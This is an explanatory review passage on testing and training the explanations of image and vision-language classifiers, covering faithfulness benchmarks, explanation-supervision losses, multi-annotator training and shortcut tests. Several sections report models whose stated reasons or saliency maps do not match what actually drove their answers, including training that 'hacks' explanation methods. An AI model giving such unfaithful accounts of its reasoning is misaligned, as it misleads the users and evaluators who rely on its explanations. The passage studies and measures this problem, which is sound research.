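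The study also shows how a faithfulness score can be misleadingly high. A simpler version of the test counts a failure only when the answer changes and neither explanation mentions the object. If the answer changes in 5 of 100 pairs and the explanations omit the object in 4 of those 5, the score is still 0.96.

Image editing can itself affect the answer. As a control, the researchers ran photographs through the same editor without removing anything, and the answers changed less than when an object was removed. In a manual check of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 88%.

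### Editing the reason a model gives

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, start from the model's own explanation instead of choosing an object in advance. If the explanation for the answer "racket" cites the strings, they replace the strings with a solid surface and ask the model again. They then check whether the new answer fits the edited picture and whether the new explanation relies only on features that are still there. The model passes if both are true.

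Their rule allows for several sufficient reasons. A model that identified a car by its headlights, tires and windshield may still answer "car" after the headlights are removed, as long as its explanation no longer includes them. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that if the answer stays the same after the cited features are removed, this can be a sign that the explanation is unfaithful. That inference is unsafe when the picture contains other sufficient evidence, such as the robin's wing and tail.

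On 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, average scores for six models ranged from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer, stronger models exist as of late 2026 and may score higher. The scores depend on the language model that selects the features and judges the responses. With GPT-5.2 in that role, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the image editor.

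A failure in this test is easier to interpret than a pass, but it can still have more than one cause. A model that keeps citing strings on a solid paddle may have invented its reason, or it may have misread the new picture. A model that describes pictures accurately could pass even if its stated reasons had no influence on its answers. Ding and colleagues accept that a pass shows only that their edits revealed no inconsistency.

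All such tests also have to separate the effect of the edit from the model's normal variation. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and that a change as small as a missing comma can alter its answer. One run before an edit and one after are therefore weak evidence of the edit's effect.

### Do plausibility and faithfulness move together?

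The results for saliency maps were mixed. Saliency-Bench found that overlap with its references correlated positively with scores on a faithfulness test, though the strength of the correlation varied. Kazmierczak and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's ratings and their own faithfulness test.

For written explanations, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *CAuSE*. They used a small language model to explain the answers of classifiers that take both images and text. One version learned mainly to imitate human explanations, while the full CAuSE version also learned to follow the classifier's behavior. The researchers measured plausibility by BLEU-4 similarity to human explanations. To test faithfulness, they altered the classifier's internal representation so that its answer should change, and checked whether the explainer's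 answer changed in the same way. The consistency score below combines this result with the share of outputs that contained a usable answer.

| Classifier and dataset | BLEU-4: imitation | BLEU-4: CAuSE | Consistency: imitation | Consistency: CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB, Hateful Memes | 0.59 | 0.58 | 18.2 | 52.7 |
| VisualBERT, VQA-X | 0.41 | 0.19 | 11.4 | 40.2 |
| FLAVA, VQA-X | 0.45 | 0.07 | 41.5 | 44.9 |
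| Qwen-VL, e-SNLI-VE | 0.22 | 0.18 | 77.9 | 80.8 |

CAuSE had the higher consistency score in all 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. Its BLEU-4 score, which measures similarity to human explanations, was lower in 11 and the same in one. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, but its size varied widely. With FLAVA on VQA-X, consistency rose slightly and BLEU-4 lost most of its value, while on Hateful Memes consistency rose a lot and BLEU-4 barely fell. But the gain on Hateful Memes came from a rise in usable outputs from 10% to 50%, and consistency among the usable outputs fell from 83% to 55%.

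One example shows why a less human explanation can be more informative. Asked whether a photograph showed a storm, the classifier answered "yes". The imitation version's explanation referred to the sky above the clouds, much as a person's had. CAuSE's explanation was "yes because it is black and white", which suggests that the classifier may have used the lack of colour as a shortcut.

The example does not show that the classifier answered "yes" for the stated reason. The consistency score depends on whether the explainer's answer matches the classifier's, so a "yes" followed by a false reason could also count as faithful. Testing the stated reason would require adding colour to the photograph and checking whether the classifier still answered "yes".

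## What does agreement mean once models are trained on human explanations?

Accurate models don't always use a reason that people would give, but developers can try to train models that do. In *explanation supervision*, they train a classifier on people's explanations as well as on labels, so that it learns to rely on the features people marked. If this works, maps that look right to people will also be faithful, but the model may instead learn to produce maps that resemble people's explanations while still using the snow to recognize the fox.

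Training adjusts a network's numbers to make a quantity called the *loss* as small as possible. An ordinary classifier has a single loss, which is high when the labels are wrong. Explanation supervision adds a second term:

L = L_label + λ · L_explanation.

The second term measures how far the model's saliency map departs from the human annotation, and λ sets how much that counts.

### How the loss treats a valid alternative

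One common version, the L1 loss, averages the absolute difference between the map and the annotation over every cell of the image. It is lowest when the map fills the marked area evenly and is empty everywhere else. Another version penalizes only the share of the map's weight that falls outside the marked area.

In the earlier picture of a bird, the head fills 10 of the 100 cells and the wing fills 15. The table gives the loss for four maps, each weighting its cells equally.

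| Cells in the map | L1, head annotated | L1, union of head and wing | Share outside, head annotated | Share outside, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| wing | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| head and wing | 0.15 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10 cells of background | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |

If the only annotation is the head, both versions push the model away from the wing. The L1 loss penalizes the wing more than a patch of background, because the wing is larger. With the union as the target, L1 still pushes the model to use both parts. Only the combination in the last column lets the model use the head, the wing or both. But a union also includes careless marks, so if one annotator had marked the branch under the bird, the model could rely on it without penalty.

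*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four losses for guiding models' explanations, using everyday photographs with boxes around the objects. Models trained with the L1 loss generally had the highest IoU, while those trained with the "Energy" loss, which rewards the share of an explanation's positive weight that falls inside the boxes, scored highest on that share. A benchmark can therefore favour one model over another simply because that model's training loss resembles the benchmark's metric.

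Guiding a model with boxes on only 25 photographs, 1% of one training set, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points. But across the experiments, better agreement usually came with somewhat lower accuracy. Rao and colleagues point out that an object's surroundings also help to identify it in the test photographs, and that guidance discourages models from using those surroundings.

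Training on an annotation that leaves out good evidence can also make a model less accurate. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, prove that the best possible classifier using only some of the relevant features has an average error at least as high as that of the best one using them all. (They did not write *Agree, Disagree, Explain*.) The error is strictly higher if a missing feature adds information about the label. For example, ignoring a bird's wing doesn't increase the error if the head always identifies the species, but it does if the head is sometimes blurred.

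### Several annotators in MAGI

With several annotations per image, a developer has to decide how to combine them during training. Zhang, Gu and colleagues, in *MAGI* (2023), address three practical problems with medical scans: annotators differ in quality, some skip images, and the data may not record who drew which outline. Their method has three parts:

1. A generator learns a row of numbers that describes each annotator's habits. It uses this, together with the scan and a consensus outline, to draw what that annotator would probably have drawn, which fills the gaps.
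2. An algorithm pairs each real outline with a generated one so that the total difference is as small as possible. This estimates who drew what.
3. The explanation loss is Σ w_u · |E_u − S|, where S is the model's map, E_u is the generated outline for annotator u, and the weights w_u add up to 1. The model learns the weights during training.

The table compares the accuracy of MAGI with that of simpler ways to use the annotations.

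| Training | Pancreatic tumours | Lung nodules |
|---|---|---|
| labels only | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| one random annotation at a time | 86.4% | 66.8% |
| average loss over all annotations | 88.9% | 67.1% |
| consensus of at least half | 88.8% | 67.4% |
| MAGI | 90.0% | 69.0% |

MAGI did best on both datasets, but by small margins. For pancreatic tumours, its lead over the average loss was about three of the 281 test scans.

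Averaging and consensus gave nearly the same results, perhaps because they have nearly the same target. When annotators mark each cell 0 or 1, the value with the smallest average distance from their marks is the one most of them chose. The map that minimizes an average L1 loss is therefore the majority vote, which can leave out a valid reason that only a minority marked.

MAGI's weights change how much each annotator counts but don't remove this problem. Zhang and colleagues intend them to favour annotators who make fewer errors, but the formula measures only distance from the model's map. With those distances fixed, the loss is lowest when all the weight goes to the annotator the model agrees with most.

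The method treats disagreement largely as noise around one correct outline. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues added noise along the edges of the outlines and used the consensus of the noisy versions as the "ground truth". The generator learned one annotator's tendency to draw small outlines and another's to draw large ones. Treating disagreement as noise makes sense when everyone is tracing the same nodule, but not when annotators mark different valid reasons.

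A training rule could keep the alternatives apart by comparing the map only with the nearest annotation, as best-match scoring does. Zhang and colleagues mention such a rule in their review of earlier work but did not include it in the comparison.

### Penalizing only what nobody marked

In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (May 2026), Faruqui and Dubey took the union of radiologists' boxes on chest X-rays and penalized the share of the strongest half of the model's explanation map that fell outside it. They did not require the map to fill the boxes, because a box can contain mostly healthy tissue, and a model trained to fill it would learn to spread its evidence too widely.

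The researchers trained 224 networks on seven findings, with different losses and four strengths of guidance. As guidance became stronger, median accuracy stayed about the same and mean accuracy fell slightly. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the example they describe in detail, the guided network's peak accuracy was about 1% lower than that of a network trained on labels alone.

Stronger guidance concentrated more of the maps' total weight inside the boxes, but the maps touched fewer of the boxes. We would expect this if the networks were free to use one marked region and ignore the rest. The share of the maps' strongest half that fell inside the boxes also went down, even though the explanation loss is 1 minus this share. Faruqui and Dubey say that weaker guidance gives broader maps, which overlap the boxes more easily. This explains why those maps touch more boxes, but not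 why the share fell when training gave it more weight.

A union can also cover too much. One X-ray may show several abnormalities, and if a single mask combined all their boxes, a map for "enlarged heart" could get credit for highlighting a lung lesion. A follow-up paper, *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, October 2026), therefore uses a separate map and union for each abnormality. The model can still rely on any of the regions that radiologists marked for the same finding.

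The table compares training on labels alone with the strongest guidance. Micro-F1 is an F1 score that pools the decisions on all 14 abnormalities.

| Network | Map weight inside boxes: labels only | Map weight inside boxes: guided | Micro-F1: labels only | Micro-F1: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
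| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Agreement rose to between four and eleven times its original level, while classification performance changed little. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the small differences in F1 may be due to chance.

These figures could mean that the networks switched to the marked regions, which were about as useful as their old clues, or that they kept some of the old clues and mainly their maps changed. The F1 scores can't show which happened because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Faruqui and Dubey caution that better agreement does not establish causal faithfulness, since they used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to measure the result.

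### Teaching networks where people click

ClickMe is an online game in which a player clicks to uncover parts of a picture until a neural network recognizes the object. The clicks therefore record what people think will help a network, which may differ from what they use to recognize the object themselves. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures, in which each pixel's value is the probability that a player clicked it.

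Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these maps with the saliency maps of 84 networks. They calculated a rank correlation for each picture and divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players. The best network reached 38% of the human level, and more accurate networks tended to score lower.

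They then trained networks with the *neural harmonizer*, which penalizes differences between the two maps at several levels of blur. A vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by about 4%. None of the 84 networks had come close to this level of agreement without being trained for it.

The case for training models on human explanations is that it may correct the model itself. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that saliency methods had done little to help people understand models in complex cases. One hypothesis was that the models needed to reason more like humans. A saliency map highlighting a fox's ears would be much easier to interpret if the classifier actually used the ears.

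The harmonizer still has a single target for each picture, the average of the players' clicks, so it penalizes a network that uses only one of two equally popular features.

Fel and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on saliency maps. They showed 199 people pictures that revealed only some of the pixels ranked most important in a similar game with human partners. The participants had about half a second to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The researchers gave networks the same task and compared how accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. The harmonized transformer followed the human curve much more closely than the ordinary one, although it had not been trained on this task.

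This is good evidence that the network had learned to use the features people chose, but it does not show that the network had stopped using others. A network may recognize a fox from its ears when nothing else is visible and still rely on the snow when given the whole photograph.

### Did the reasons change, or only the maps?

A network can lower the explanation loss without changing what it relies on. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found this with text classifiers. Training could "hack" some explanation methods, making the guided map resemble the human rationale with little evidence that the model relied more on the marked words. The study recommends also checking the model with explanation methods not used in training.

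A second explanation method can reveal a discrepancy, but it may be unfaithful too. A stronger test changes the pictures so that the human reason and the shortcut lead to different labels. Rao and colleagues ran such a test on Waterbirds-100, a dataset in which every training picture shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, while the test pictures mix the backgrounds. Without guidance, a network correctly classified 43.4% of waterbirds on land. After guidance with boxes on 1% of the training pictures, it correctly classified 56.1% with the Energy loss and 51.1% with L1.

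Guidance had changed the network's labels as well as its maps. But 56.1% is not far above chance for a choice between two labels, so the network probably still relied heavily on the background. Maps that fell mostly on the birds would have understated this reliance.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, avoid saliency maps in both training and testing. Their training alternates between two steps. In one, the network learns from the labels as usual. In the other, it sees only the part of the picture that explains the label, and an added layer learns to make the features of the full picture resemble those of the marked part. They then use three tests to check whether the network has learned the suggested reason.

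Tao and Shokri trained networks on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, all with rectangular bodies. They then tested the networks on drawings without the bodies, where head shape still distinguished the two animals. With 50 training drawings, networks trained only on labels classified 58.7% of the test drawings correctly, compared with 61.6% for an older method that adds an explanation loss and 77.2% for the new method. The advantage disappeared with 1,000 training drawings, nine-tenths of them from one class.

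Networks trained separately on the same 50 drawings gave the same answer 56.0% of the time with labels alone and 92.7% of the time with the new method. The higher agreement suggests that the networks learned a common rule, but that rule could be wrong. When several reasons are valid, the higher agreement may also mean that training removed the alternatives.

Tao and Shokri gave the networks a shortcut by adding to each training picture a square whose position or colour gave away the label. They then tested the networks on pictures without the square. The networks trained with the new method were the most accurate, so they had relied on the square less than the others had.

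These tests are more informative than another comparison of maps because each measures what the network does, but they don't identify the exact feature it used. A network that recognizes a fox by the sloping sides of its head would pass the first test, even if the annotation marked only the point at the top. Tao and Shokri also acknowledge that their method cannot force a network to use only the right reasons. The experiments covered small networks and two-way choices, and only one of the three datasets contained photographs.

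Higher accuracy on ordinary test data can't replace such tests, because the extra training signal could improve accuracy in other ways. Training on human explanations also doesn't reliably raise accuracy. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes earlier findings on training with human rationales for text as mixed, with mostly no improvement in one study that used eye-tracking data.

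### What a high score still shows

A high score on new pictures shows that the model has learned to produce maps like people's, not just memorized its training annotations. Users will probably find such maps easier to read. What the score indicates about the model's reasons depends on what the training changed.

In the earlier formula, p is how often the model uses the human reason, q is the chance that the map shows that reason when the model used it, and r is the chance that the map shows it when the model did not.

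| | p | q | r | Maps that agree with people | Model used the human reason when the map agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before guidance | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 52% | 46% |
| Guidance changed only the maps | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95% | 30% |
| Guidance changed the reasons | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 90% | 96% |

The last two models both have high agreement, but the one that scores slightly higher seldom uses the human reason. A user who trusted its maps would be wrong more often than before the training, even though the maps scored better on the usual measure.

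Evaluators therefore need to know whether a model was trained on human explanations and, if so, which annotations, saliency method and form of loss the training used. Otherwise they may overlook a guided model's advantage over an unguided one, which is that it was trained on the kind of explanations used to score it. New annotations and a different saliency method make the comparison fairer, but an evaluator has to test the guided fox classifier on an image of a fox on grass to find out whether it still uses the snow.
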